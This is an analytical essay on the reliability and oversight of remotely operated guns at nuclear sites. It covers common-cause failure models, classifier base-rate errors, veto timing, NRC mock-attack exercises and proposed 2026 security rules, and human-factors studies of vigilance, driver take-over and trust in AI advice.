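Very little public information exists on how often remote guns malfunction or how often their operators misjudge a target. Arithmetic shows which of these figures matter most, though it can't supply them. The inputs in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a named source, and they describe no real site.

### Three commands and one in a million

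According to the U.S. Department of Energy's 2008 standard for remote guns, three separate and independent commands bring the chance of simultaneous failure below one in a million, which "may negate the need for further safety analysis". The standard doesn't derive the number or say what period it covers, such as a year or the life of the gun.

One way to reach it is to suppose that each command has a 1% chance per year (p) of developing a hidden fault that imitates it, and that nobody finds the fault before the year ends. If the three faults are independent, the chance of having all of them is:

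p³ = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A site with 50 such guns would expect an inadvertent shot from this cause once in 20,000 years.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if faults in the three commands are independent. If they are, then when one command is false, the chance that the other two are also false is one in 10,000. The chance is much higher if there is water in the cabinet that houses all three circuits, because the water could make all three commands false. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats several safeguards they had counted as independent.

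The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, trace it to the nuclear industry in 1974 and found 20 versions of it. The model splits a component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that hit all the redundant components together, and the remainder, 1 − β, strikes each component separately. For three commands:

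P(all three fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)³ + βp

If 5% of failures are shared, the second term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is 500 times one in a million. At that rate, the site with 50 guns would average one shot every 40 years.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Independent failures, per million gun-years | Common-cause failures, per million gun-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 100 |
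| 5% | 0.86 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 1,000 |

Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the last column, the shared term, so the obvious improvements achieve little. A fourth command would cut the independent term by a factor of about a hundred but leave the shared term at 500. Parts that fail a tenth as often would cut the independent term a thousandfold but the shared term only tenfold. With the original parts, β would have to be 0.01% to reduce the shared term to one in a million.

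### Is 5% a fair guess?

No β for remotely operated guns appears to be public. The best records come from American nuclear power plants, and *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts there estimate such fractions. Alpha factors are shares of failure events, and α₂ is the share in which exactly two components fail together. For electric pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 1.1%. Each of those events disables two pumps, so for a pair, β, the fraction of individual pump failures that are shared, is about 2%. For failures with environmental causes, such as heat, fire or debris, the same conversion gives a β of nearly 7%.

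Five per cent is therefore a believable figure for some equipment, but a figure for pumps may not apply to firing circuits. The estimates also vary a lot by component. Ma and colleagues found that, in the starting estimates analysts use before adding data on particular equipment, the fractions for pumps were 40–70% below the general average, while those for strainers were two to three times the average.

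The simple model assumes that every shared cause disables all the components, which is roughly right for a pair. For larger groups, Govardhan Rao and colleagues note, it predicts lower reliability than operators observe. In nuclear records from 1997 to 2020, only 69 of 405 common-cause events were complete, meaning that all the redundant components failed. If only one in six shared faults reached all three of a gun's commands, the shared term would fall from 500 per million to about 83, which is still more than 80 times the one-in-a-million figure.

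Recorded common-cause events at the plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data for their estimates. There are far fewer remote guns, and nobody appears to keep a comparable public record for them.

If one computer prepares all three commands, it's misleading to treat them as three channels with a small β, because one computer fault can affect all of them every time. Ma and colleagues recommend that analysts model such a dependency explicitly instead of including it in a statistical fraction. The gun standard's hard-wired circuit helps, because it gives at least one command a path that the computer does not control. But to know whether the one-in-a-million figure applies, a buyer would still need the wiring diagram and some of the "further safety analysis" that the figure supposedly makes unnecessary.

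### How engineers lower β

A site can reduce shared faults by making the commands less alike and keeping them apart. In several methods in the review by Govardhan Rao and colleagues, experts estimate β from a checklist of such defences, including separation, complexity, operating procedures and training. For a gun, these defences might include running the cables by different routes, using different switches, and having a second technician check the first one's work. Because the estimate depends on judgement, two careful experts may give the same gun different values.

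Regular testing helps less against shared faults than against separate ones. If a technician clears hidden faults every month, three separate ones have very little time to accumulate. But a lightning strike that imitates all three commands at once would fire the gun before any test could help. Testing can help when the shared cause acts slowly. For example, heat might damage one circuit days before the next, and a self-check that caught the first failure would leave time for repairs. IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, allows for this by giving detected failures their own β.

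Tests matter more once an operator has enabled and armed the gun, because it then needs only the fire command to shoot. A hidden fault with the same effect as that command might fire the gun as soon as the operator released the safeties. If such a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year and no one tests for it, the chance that it is present could be nearly 1% by the end of the year, 10,000 times the figure for the idle gun. Monthly tests would cut this to less than 0.1%. The standard requires the gun to support routine function tests but does not specify how often a site must run them.

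### Why a very accurate classifier is mostly wrong

None of this concerns a gun that works perfectly and shoots the wrong person. Suppose a site uses a classifier, which is software that sorts whatever the sensors detect into "hostile" and "harmless". The assumptions are:

- The sensors make 10,000 harmless detections a year, of employees, deer, plastic bags and so on.
- A real intrusion happens once in ten years.
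- The classifier labels 0.1% of the harmless cases "hostile" and never misses a real intruder.

A salesman could fairly call this classifier 99.9% accurate. Over ten years it would produce the following labels.

| What the sensors detected | Labelled hostile | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 harmless things | 100 | 99,900 |
| 1 real intrusion | 1 | 0 |

Of the 101 "hostile" labels, 100 are false, or about 99%. In general, if H is the number of harmless detections per year, f the fraction of them that the classifier gets wrong, R the number of real intrusions per year and s the fraction of those it catches:

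false share = Hf ÷ (Hf + Rs) = 10 ÷ (10 + 0.1) ≈ 99%

The classifier is good, but real intrusions are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless cases produces far more false "hostile" labels than true ones. For a "hostile" label to be as likely true as false, that error rate would have to be one in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that takes about 300,000 harmless detections without a mistake, which this site would need 30 years to collect. It could use data from other sites, but their lighting, uniforms and wildlife might be different.

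A human check removes some of the false labels, but the estimate of how many, like the one for the three commands, depends on whether the errors are independent. If the operator independently approved only 1% of the false labels, he would wrongly shoot once in ten years. But he looks at the same picture as the classifier, and a pipe that it labels a rifle may look like one to him too. If he approved 20% of the false labels for that reason, he would wrongly shoot twice a year.

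The result depends on the base rate, the share of sensor detections that are real intruders, which rises during an attack. Suppose a site knows from other evidence that attackers are inside, and in the next hour the sensors detect five attackers and 50 harmless people. The same classifier would correctly label all five attackers "hostile" and mislabel, on average, 0.05 harmless people, so 99% of its "hostile" labels would be right. An automatic mode that would be indefensible on an ordinary day could be quite accurate for that hour, provided the site is right that an attack is under way.

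### Can the supervisor say no in time?

In this example a machine announces that it is about to fire, waits w seconds, and fires unless a supervisor stops it. The assumptions are that he always notices the announcement and correctly wants to stop the machine, and that the link adds a total delay (d) of 0.3 seconds. His response time follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and no negative values. Its median (m) is 3 seconds and its log standard deviation (σ) is 0.5, so about two thirds of his responses take between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds.

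The chance that the stop arrives in time is:

P(in time) = Φ( ln((w − d) ÷ m) ÷ σ )

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, gives the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. For a 5-second wait, (5 − 0.3) ÷ 3 is about 1.57, its natural logarithm is about 0.45, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.90. About 82% of the area lies to the left of 0.90.

| Wait before firing | Stops in time, median response 3 seconds | Stops in time, median response 6 seconds | Wrong shots a year from ten false labels, at the 3-second median |
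|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 13% | under 1% | 8.7 |
| 5 seconds | 82% | 31% | 1.8 |
| 10 seconds | 99% | 83% | 0.1 |

The last column combines this calculation with the classifier's ten false labels a year. At an 82% success rate, the system would shoot at something harmless, sometimes a deer, almost twice a year.

The middle column shows how much the result depends on the median. Three seconds may be long enough to react to an alarm but too short to work out what a stranger is doing. The experiments in a later section give a better idea of real response times. To allow for more of the slowest responses and raise the success rate from 99% to 99.9%, the machine would have to wait about 14 seconds.

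The most optimistic assumption is probably that the supervisor always notices. If he misses one case in ten because he is looking at another screen, a 10-second wait saves 89% of the people instead of 99%, and no wait, however long, can save more than 90%.

### Permission fails in another way

If the gun instead needs the operator's permission to fire, a slow response can't cause a shooting. The same formula gives the chance that the operator decides before the intruder gets past, where w is the time the intruder takes. If that is 5 seconds, the operator is too slow in 18% of cases.

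Over ten years at a 5-second limit, the gun with a veto shoots at about 18 harmless targets because the supervisor responds too late. The gun that needs permission has an 18% chance of missing the one real intruder for the same reason. The ratio of these expected errors is 100 to one at any time limit, because there are 100 false labels for every true one and the supervisor is equally likely to be late for either. On these assumptions, a site should prefer the veto only if it considers a missed intruder more than 100 times as bad as a shot at something harmless.

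The risk of a nuclear explosion, which could kill far more than 100 people, is a weak reason for a plutonium site to accept 100 false labels for each true one. An intruder who gets past the gun still has to get past the walls and the guards and then do something with the material. The law on deadly force also wouldn't let a site trade the lives of its own cleaners against that risk. During the hour with five known attackers, the ratio reverses to 100 true labels for each false one, and the case for a veto becomes much stronger.

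This comparison assumes that the operator's judgement is equally good in both systems, but requiring his permission puts particular strain on it. An operator who sees the intruder running for the door knows he will be blamed if he is late, so he may approve before he is sure. Suppose he wrongly approves 1% of false labels when he has time to look and 10% when he hurries. Wrong shots then rise from one in ten years to one a year. A shorter time limit therefore hurts both systems. It leaves the operator too little time to veto a wrong shot, and where his permission is required, it leads to missed intruders or hasty approvals.

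How long a site can wait depends on the ground the gun covers. A man running at five metres a second takes 20 seconds to cross 100 metres of open ground, which is enough for the 14-second wait, but he takes three seconds to cross a 15-metre corridor. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses the 100 metres in five seconds.

### When the link fails

All these figures assume that the operator has a working connection to the gun. If the connection fails, a gun that follows the Energy Department's standard disarms, which protects bystanders but weakens the defence until the connection returns.

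Losing the link to the gun weakens a site's defense much more if outages tend to coincide with attacks. Suppose the link is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the site defeats 90% of attacks with the gun and 60% without it. If attacks come at random times, the outages lower overall effectiveness from 90% to 89.97%. But an attack can itself damage equipment and cause an outage. If the gun is down during a fifth of attacks, effectiveness falls to 84%.

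This makes the case for a fail-secure gun stronger than one might expect. During nine hours of outages a year, the sensors would detect something harmless about ten times, and the classifier would wrongly label one of these detections hostile about once a century. If a fifth of real intrusions came with an outage, the gun would face a real intruder once in 50 years, so it would shoot two attackers for every harmless target.

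The argument depends on what else cuts the connection. A fire could cut it, and would also send 200 employees running past the gun through smoke. If the classifier misjudged 1% of them in those conditions, the gun would shoot two people with nobody able to stop it. One such fire every 20 years would reverse the ratio, giving more than five wrong targets for each attacker. A site would have to know whether its outages were mostly attacks or mostly accidents, and it will have had too few of either to be sure. The standard's choice is easier to defend because a shooting can't be undone, while the site can replace lost protection by other means.

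### Backup power, guards and barriers

Backup power is the cheapest remedy, and the standard requires a self-test of both the backup power and the communications. But backup power doesn't help when a link is broken, and it can share a weakness with the system it backs up. Ma and colleagues give the example of a diesel generator that fails because its fuel tanks are empty. A second generator fed from the same tanks would also fail.

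A second communication link has the same limit. If each link is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the failures are independent, both are down together for about half a minute a year. If 5% of the failures are shared, both are down for about 26 minutes. That is still far less than nine hours, but most of those minutes come from events serious enough to disable both links, and the site may need the gun during those events.

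Human guards can take over guarding the approach without a communications link and can recognise a colleague, but they have to be close. In the hypothetical break-in, sending them after the gun fails would leave the site 90 seconds short, the same shortfall as with no gun. A guard posted nearby would solve this, but staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time people.

Barriers keep working during an outage. If the site added barriers that delayed intruders by more than 90 seconds between the fence and the material, its guards could arrive in time even with the gun switched off.

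Barriers also help when the gun is on. An inner fence that kept out almost everyone without business there might reduce the harmless detections in front of the gun from 10,000 a year to 100. The same classifier would then give one false label in ten years, which is also the rate of real intrusions. If the 15-metre corridor had an extra door that took ten seconds to force, the operator would have 13 seconds instead of three.

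But a barrier only delays an attacker. It also slows employees every working day, has to let them out in a fire, and can't stop a drone from flying over it. The site still needs someone, at a console or in the corridor, who can stop the attacker before the barrier fails.

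## What exercises and simulations at nuclear sites show

Nuclear sites test their defences with mock attacks and computer models of attacks. Both methods can supply some of the numbers that a calculation would otherwise have to assume, such as how long guards take to arrive and how many gunfights they win. Both are much worse at measuring whether a guard or operator would shoot the wrong person.

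### How a mock attack works

In a force-on-force exercise at a reactor, a team playing the attackers tries to reach and disable important equipment, and the guards try to stop them. Both sides have rifles that fire laser pulses, and they wear sensors that register hits. Controllers keep everyone safe and rule on events the sensors can't register, such as whether a simulated explosive would have opened a door. Meanwhile, a second set of guards with live ammunition protects the plant.

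Each plant works out its target sets, which are combinations of equipment and staff actions that keep the reactor safe. To win, the attackers have to disable or prevent everything in one set. For example, if either of two pumps can cool the fuel, they have to disable both.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run these exercises at commercial plants since 1991. After September 2001, Congress required one at every plant every three years, according to the Turkish news report *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* (Habertürk). Each plant also runs its own full exercise every year and smaller tactical drills in between.

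NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) points out that a full exercise tests the plant's whole defence at once. This is its main advantage over testing each part separately. A plant with good alarms, good radios and guards who shoot well can still lose because two teams of guards ran to the same door. Controllers can record when the first alarm sounded, when guards reached their positions and who was hit. These records are evidence of how likely the guards are to interrupt an attack and how likely they are to win the fight that follows.

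### What a mock attack leaves out

Guards know that a mock attack is coming, even if they don't know the hour or direction, so they are more alert than they would be after months of quiet night shifts. An exercise is therefore a poor test of whether a supervisor would notice a real alarm.

Guards in an exercise don't expect to die, so they may run across ground that they would avoid under real fire. They also don't expect to kill anyone, and some people hesitate to shoot when they know they may kill. This problem may be smaller for the operator of a remote gun, because he is out of danger in both an exercise and a real attack and his screen shows much the same picture, but he still knows that nobody will die in the exercise.

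Exercises are also too rare to measure a plant's success rate. A plant that would defeat 80% of attacks has about an even chance of winning three exercises in a row, which takes nine years at one exercise every three years. A plant would have to win 59 exercises in a row to show with 95% confidence that it would defeat at least 95% of attacks. That would take 177 years, or 59 if its own yearly exercises counted too, and by then it would have different guards and equipment.

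The risk of mistaken engagements is even harder to judge from exercises, because most of the strangers running towards the reactor in a mock attack are attackers, while almost everyone a sensor detects on an ordinary day is harmless. An operator who shot at every stranger could do well in the exercise and still shoot harmless people during normal operations.

A site could measure how often operators shoot innocent people by adding actors to its exercises who play lost contractors and frightened electricians. If operators encountered 300 of these actors and shot none, the site could be 95% confident that the true rate of mistaken shootings was below about 1% under those conditions. Testing the operator of a remote gun requires only a screen and a few actors, so the site could run 300 encounters in weeks. Sandia's public account of testing the Y-12 guns against mock attackers does not include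 a count of people shot by mistake.

The NRC keeps the details of its exercises secret because a list of failed defences would help a real attacker. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how much an exercise at a particular plant proved.

### How a computer model works

A computer can simulate an attack thousands of times. Analysts start with a map of the site and add how long each barrier should hold, how often each sensor detects someone, where the guards are and how well they shoot. The program then simulates the attack, using random numbers to decide uncertain events such as whether a shot hits. The share of runs that the guards win is the estimate of how effective the site's security is.

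If the guards win 80% of 10,000 simulation runs, the uncertainty from random draws is less than one percentage point either way. That margin doesn't include errors in the inputs, and the inputs that describe people are the hardest to get right.

Suppose four attackers need 20 seconds to cross open ground that one remote gun covers. The operator first decides that they are attackers, and then takes three seconds to aim at and hit each one. The model's answer depends heavily on how long it allows for the decision:

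| Time to decide | Hits, in seconds after the attackers appear | Attackers who get across |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8, 11, 14 and 17 | 0 |
| 12 seconds | 15 and 18 | 2 |

An analyst who took the five-second figure from a shooting range, where every target is hostile, would recommend this gun too confidently. The model also won't show that the operator would sometimes shoot employees unless the analyst puts employees on the map and gives the operator some chance of mistaking them for attackers.

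Better models could also show that a plant has more time than its guards assume. *Physical Security Pathway* (Osborn, 2022) describes plans at Sandia to link attack simulations to models of how a damaged reactor heats up. After attackers wreck a pump, the fuel takes time to overheat, and staff may be able to prevent a meltdown by connecting portable equipment. Counting those actions would lengthen the time guards have to succeed. But the outcome would then also depend on someone connecting the equipment soon after, or even during, a gunfight.

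### Remote guns for commercial reactors

Osborn led the physical security part of the Light Water Reactor Sustainability programme, a Department of Energy research effort to keep existing reactors running. His first research priority was a ROWS. The programme started from Sentry-II, a remote gun that the government already had. Osborn classes Sentry-II as a ROWS, not an autonomous sentry gun, despite its name.

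By April 2022, Sandia had done preliminary modelling of Sentry-II with power companies. Xcel Energy, Entergy and Constellation took part in the ROWS work, as did the NRC. For that year, Osborn listed several further tasks:

- model mock attacks on a proposed pilot plant to find the best places for the guns
- give the NRC a technical basis for its review, covering security, safety and cybersecurity
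- compare data on human performance with the assumptions in the NRC's exercises
- evaluate a four-stage approach to deployment.

These are aims. Osborn's slides give no results from the modelling and don't describe the four stages. Sandia was collecting data on people during the Energy Department's marksman training. This data should help in modelling how quickly and accurately people shoot. It would be much less useful for modelling how they decide whether to shoot, because a trainee on a range doesn't have to work out whether the target is an attacker or a maintenance worker.

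Osborn expected remote guns to reduce the number of guards who respond to an attack and to help more of the security force survive. The improved survival is easy to believe, since an operator behind thick walls is hard to shoot. Osborn gave no figure for the reduction in guards, which depends on who operates the guns. It took two people to bring the Y-12 guns into action, and staffing two seats around the clock takes about ten employees. A plant that hired new operators for both seats would have to remove more than two guard posts before it saved money on salaries. It would save more if people already on duty could operate the guns, but they might be busy with alarms when the guns were needed.

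The programme's short-term goal was to let plants operate "nearer the staffing requirements" of the NRC's rule, which implies that plants employ more armed responders than the rule's minimum of ten. The size of their guard forces probably depends more on the need to defeat the design basis threat than on that minimum.

Osborn hoped to support deployment at one or more candidate sites within three years, or by about 2025. Sandia was still studying remote guns for existing reactors in 2024, and no power company appears to have announced a working one since.

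### Filtering nuisance alarms

Deliberate Motion Analytics, second on Osborn's list, is an algorithm that combines data from several kinds of sensor to determine whether someone is approaching a facility. One version combines radar with a thermal camera. The algorithm is designed to ignore animals and weather without missing intruders, which could make security cheaper because operators would have fewer nuisance alarms to assess.

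Sandia had finished a first pilot study with one power company by April 2022. It planned to collect at least four weeks of continuous data at two nuclear plants, at the prepared perimeter and on the rougher ground outside it. Osborn's slides include no alarm rates from the pilot, so they don't show how well the algorithm worked.

A four-week trial would be enough for a rough estimate of nuisance alarms. A site with 10,000 harmless detections a year would have about 770 in that time, although a trial in June would provide little data on alarms caused by snow. There would almost certainly be no real intruders during the trial, so Sandia would have to stage intrusions. If volunteers approached 30 times and the algorithm detected every approach, it could still be missing nearly 10% of intruders.

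A good filter would make a remote gun safer too, because fewer harmless detections would reach the classifier. The gain would be smaller if the filter and the classifier used the same camera, because a larger share of the detections that got through would be hard to classify.

### Can a commercial plant use a remote gun today?

There is no clear public answer for existing reactors. A plant could propose a ROWS under the current rule's provision for alternative measures, and it would need separate permission if the weapon was a machine gun. Security plans are secret, so the NRC could approve a remote gun without the public finding out.

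In March 2026, the NRC issued a licensing framework for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that lets builders choose a less prescriptive set of security requirements. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2026), or Regulatory Guide 5.97, describes methods the agency's staff consider acceptable under that framework. Remote guns came up during the rulemaking, since NRC (2026) lists ROWS among the abbreviations in its responses to public comments.

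Builders don't have to follow the regulatory guide, however, and can propose other methods. Those who do follow it still need the NRC to approve the plant's security programme. The guide also applies only to plants licensed under Part 53, so operators of reactors with an older type of licence can't rely on it to install a remote gun.

### The NRC's June 2026 proposal

In June, the NRC proposed to give existing plants more freedom as well. The changes most relevant to remote guns concern how many guards a plant needs and how often they practise.

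| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten, unless the NRC approves an alternative | The plant determines the number |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Full exercise at the plant | Every year | Every year |
| On-the-job training | 40 hours | The plant determines the hours |

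Over three years, a guard who now takes part in 12 drills and three full exercises would take part in six drills and one exercise. At facilities that hold the most dangerous nuclear material, the number of required exercises would also fall, from four a year to at most three.

A plant could also rely on the police or other outside forces for some or all of its armed response, but it would need the commission's approval before relying on them entirely. The NRC expects such alternatives to suit mainly new designs with security built in from the start. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements.

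The NRC's main reason is that plants should have to achieve a result rather than follow detailed instructions. A plant would still have to detect, assess and defeat the design basis threat, but could choose its own mix of people, barriers and technology. The agency says that guard training has matured, that full exercises use the most resources, and that other drills and evaluations would still catch a decline in performance. NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues in Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies.

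The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the real purpose of the proposed changes is to save money. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could sharply cut spending on guards. He considers local police a poor substitute, because they have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training and resources to fight terrorists. Department of Energy officials had a similar worry, as they expected attacks to be over before outside help arrived.

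Lyman also objects to a change in what plants must prevent. They currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The new objective is to prevent a radioactive release above certain dose limits, which for Part 53 reactors means 25 rem in two hours at the site boundary. UCS says this would allow a worse release than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. That seems right, since the NRC has estimated that nobody at that plant's boundary could have received more than about 0.1 rem. The NRC replies that existing reactors would meet the objective by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage.

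UCS does welcome stronger protection for some reactor fuels that terrorists might use in a bomb.

The savings in the NRC's estimate are modest. It expects the whole package, including changes to drug testing and paperwork, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, or roughly $45 million to $52 million a year. Spread over the country's 54 or so nuclear plants, that is less than $1 million a year each, enough to pay about six guards at $150,000. Since one post takes about five people to staff, the average plant would lose little more than one post even if all the savings came from guards. But the changes are voluntary, and an owner with remote guns might cut far more than the average.

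Removing the minimum of ten is reasonable if the NRC can tell when a smaller force is too weak. A fixed number is crude, but an inspector can check it by counting. To check that six guards and three remote guns would defeat the design basis threat, the NRC needs realistic exercises and well-founded models. The proposal therefore makes exercises more important while requiring guards to take part in fewer of them. Reducing practice is particularly risky for operators of remote guns, because they can't learn on an ordinary shift how to identify an attacker in a few seconds.

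None of this is in force yet. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, gave 23 November as the estimated date for the final rule. In July, NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to comment. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes two NRC notices published on 23 November, neither of them the security rule. No final rule appears to have come out by early December, so the minimum of ten and the yearly exercises still apply.

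### Who will run the mock attacks

In a separate decision in April 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to stop leading mock attacks and watch the plants run them instead. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its own exercises by 2028.

The decision itself is a little less definite about the timing. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) says that the change will come after the current three-year inspection cycle, and that staff must submit a transition plan by June 2028. According to the memo, the next cycle starts in 2029, so the NRC will probably lead some exercises until the end of 2028.

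Some changes will take effect sooner. Plants will have a larger role in writing the scenarios, although the NRC will still review and approve them. Inspectors will describe results as lessons and weaknesses to correct. NRC staff had also recommended two exercises per inspection, which would have given them more evidence, but the commissioners kept the number at one.

The NRC says that the wider overhaul of security inspections will use about half the resources of the old programme while keeping its basic goals, and that plants already have strong security. Lyman told reporters that the NRC would become a passive observer of shows that plant managers and staff put on, and he compared the result to professional wrestling. He argued that the change would make it harder to meet Congress's conflict-of-interest requirements.

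According to Habertürk, the NRC responds that moving from pass-or-fail tests to training greatly reduces concern about such conflicts. This argument has some merit, because a manager has less reason to arrange an easy attack if losing carries no penalty. But winning is then weaker evidence of the guards' ability, so an exercise designed for learning can improve the guards without showing the public or the NRC that they are good enough.

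How well future exercises test a plant will depend heavily on who plays the attackers. The NRC now supplies the mock attackers and the laser equipment, and the commissioners told staff to look for problems that might arise when it stops. A plant's own guards might make the test harder because they know the site unusually well, but they might also hold back to avoid embarrassing colleagues and managers they have to work with afterwards. A team from outside the company would have less reason to hold back, as long as the plant's managers couldn't choose or dismiss it.

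The NRC may also have fewer experienced people to judge what they see. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people.

The NRC's commissioners want staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines. A decline may be hard to spot, because the mock attackers, the scenarios and the way of describing results are all changing within a few years. The NRC could make comparison easier by keeping one independent team of mock attackers and a few standard scenarios in use at a sample of plants throughout the transition.

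## What experiments show about people supervising fast machines

Mock attacks are poor tests of whether a supervisor would notice an alarm on a quiet night or overrule software that had mistaken an electrician for an attacker. Psychologists have studied these failures separately, mostly with students doing tasks on computers. No participant in the experiments described here sat at the console of a real remote gun, so the value of each result depends on how closely the task resembled a guard's.

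### Watching for something that almost never happens

In 1943 Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock-like dial for more than two hours and report whenever the hand jumped two steps instead of one. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people made mistakes, and that they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

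*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews early experiments on reducing the decline in vigilance. Mackworth could reduce or even remove it by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to pay more attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

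Researchers have repeated the basic result for more than 75 years but still disagree about its cause, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point out. The cause matters to a site with a gun, because a tired operator might become more cautious, less able to tell people apart, or simply inattentive. Signal detection theory separates the first two. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone can tell a target from a harmless event, and the criterion is how sure he has to be before he reports one. If H is the share of targets he reports and F the share of harmless events he wrongly reports:

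d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an operator starts his shift by reporting 90% of intruders and 5% of harmless people, so that d′ is about 2.9. An hour later he reports only 75% of intruders. At least three different changes could produce that drop:

| What has changed after an hour | Intruders reported | Harmless people wrongly reported |
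|---|---|---|
| He wants to be surer before he reports anyone (d′ still 2.9) | 75% | 1.2% |
| He is worse at telling them apart (d′ now 2.3) | 75% | 5% |
| He looks away for a sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% |

An operator may detect fewer intruders because they have become more cautious, have become worse at telling people apart, or are looking away. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes tests that record only the detection rate because they can't distinguish these causes. A more cautious operator is also less likely to shoot an employee. One who has become worse at telling people apart needs a clearer picture or a rest, and one who is looking away needs a loud alarm. Early experiments differed on the cause. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity fell.

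A guard at an alarm console has an easier job than Mackworth's observers, because each alarm interrupts him and tells him where to look. Supervising an automatic gun is more like the observers' task, because the supervisor has to notice, without a prompt, that the gun is tracking the wrong person. But the classic experiments presented about 30 targets an hour. An operator at a site that has one intrusion in ten years would see a target about 2.6 million times less often.

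Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem. Bombs and guns are very rare in luggage, and when threats are rare, screeners become less inclined to report them and so miss more. Many airports therefore project pictures of fake threats onto the X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners then see threats more often and get regular feedback.

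A site could do the same by showing its operators recorded intruders on a training version of the console. Klein and Feltmate, however, describe an experiment that varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. As targets became more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. A screener's false alarm delays a passenger, but a gun operator who has grown used to seeing attackers might shoot a colleague. The recordings would therefore need to include many harmless people who look suspicious at first.

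### Taking control in time

A partly self-driving car sometimes has to hand control back to a driver who is looking at a phone. Take-over time is how long the driver needs to take control after the car asks or an event requires it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies of take-over time, all involving automation of level 2 or higher. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

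Published average take-over times mostly fall between one and four seconds, so the three-second median in the earlier time calculation is a reasonable starting point for a simple reaction. Drivers were quicker on average in urgent situations and when they had already done one take-over in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing another visual task. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or no request, so a gun that waits for a supervisor's veto should at least sound an alert.

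*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* also reports that the average and spread of take-over times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also make drivers less predictable. The lognormal distribution in the earlier calculation behaves the same way. With a median of 3 seconds, one response in 20 takes longer than about 7 seconds, and with a median of 6 seconds, one in 20 takes longer than about 14. A site that gives its supervisor a harder decision therefore has to lengthen the waiting time by much more than the increase in the average response time.

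Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 129 studies supplied averages, so individual drivers could have been much slower. They also warn that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well, so a fast time doesn't show that a driver took over safely.

Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars don't measure how long a supervisor needs to work out who a person is, which he must do before deciding whether to stop a gun from firing. He might well match a driver's speed if he stopped every shot, since pressing a stop button is as simple as braking, but then the gun would protect nothing. Drivers are also often asked to take over because the car has detected a situation it can't handle. If a gun mistakes an electrician for an attacker, the mistake itself wouldn't trigger a warning.

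### Bad advice that the operator can check

An operator who has noticed a person and has time to act must still decide whether to believe the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the best recent test of this decision with people training for military service. In it, 236 US Army cadets at West Point each had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change his answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

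The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

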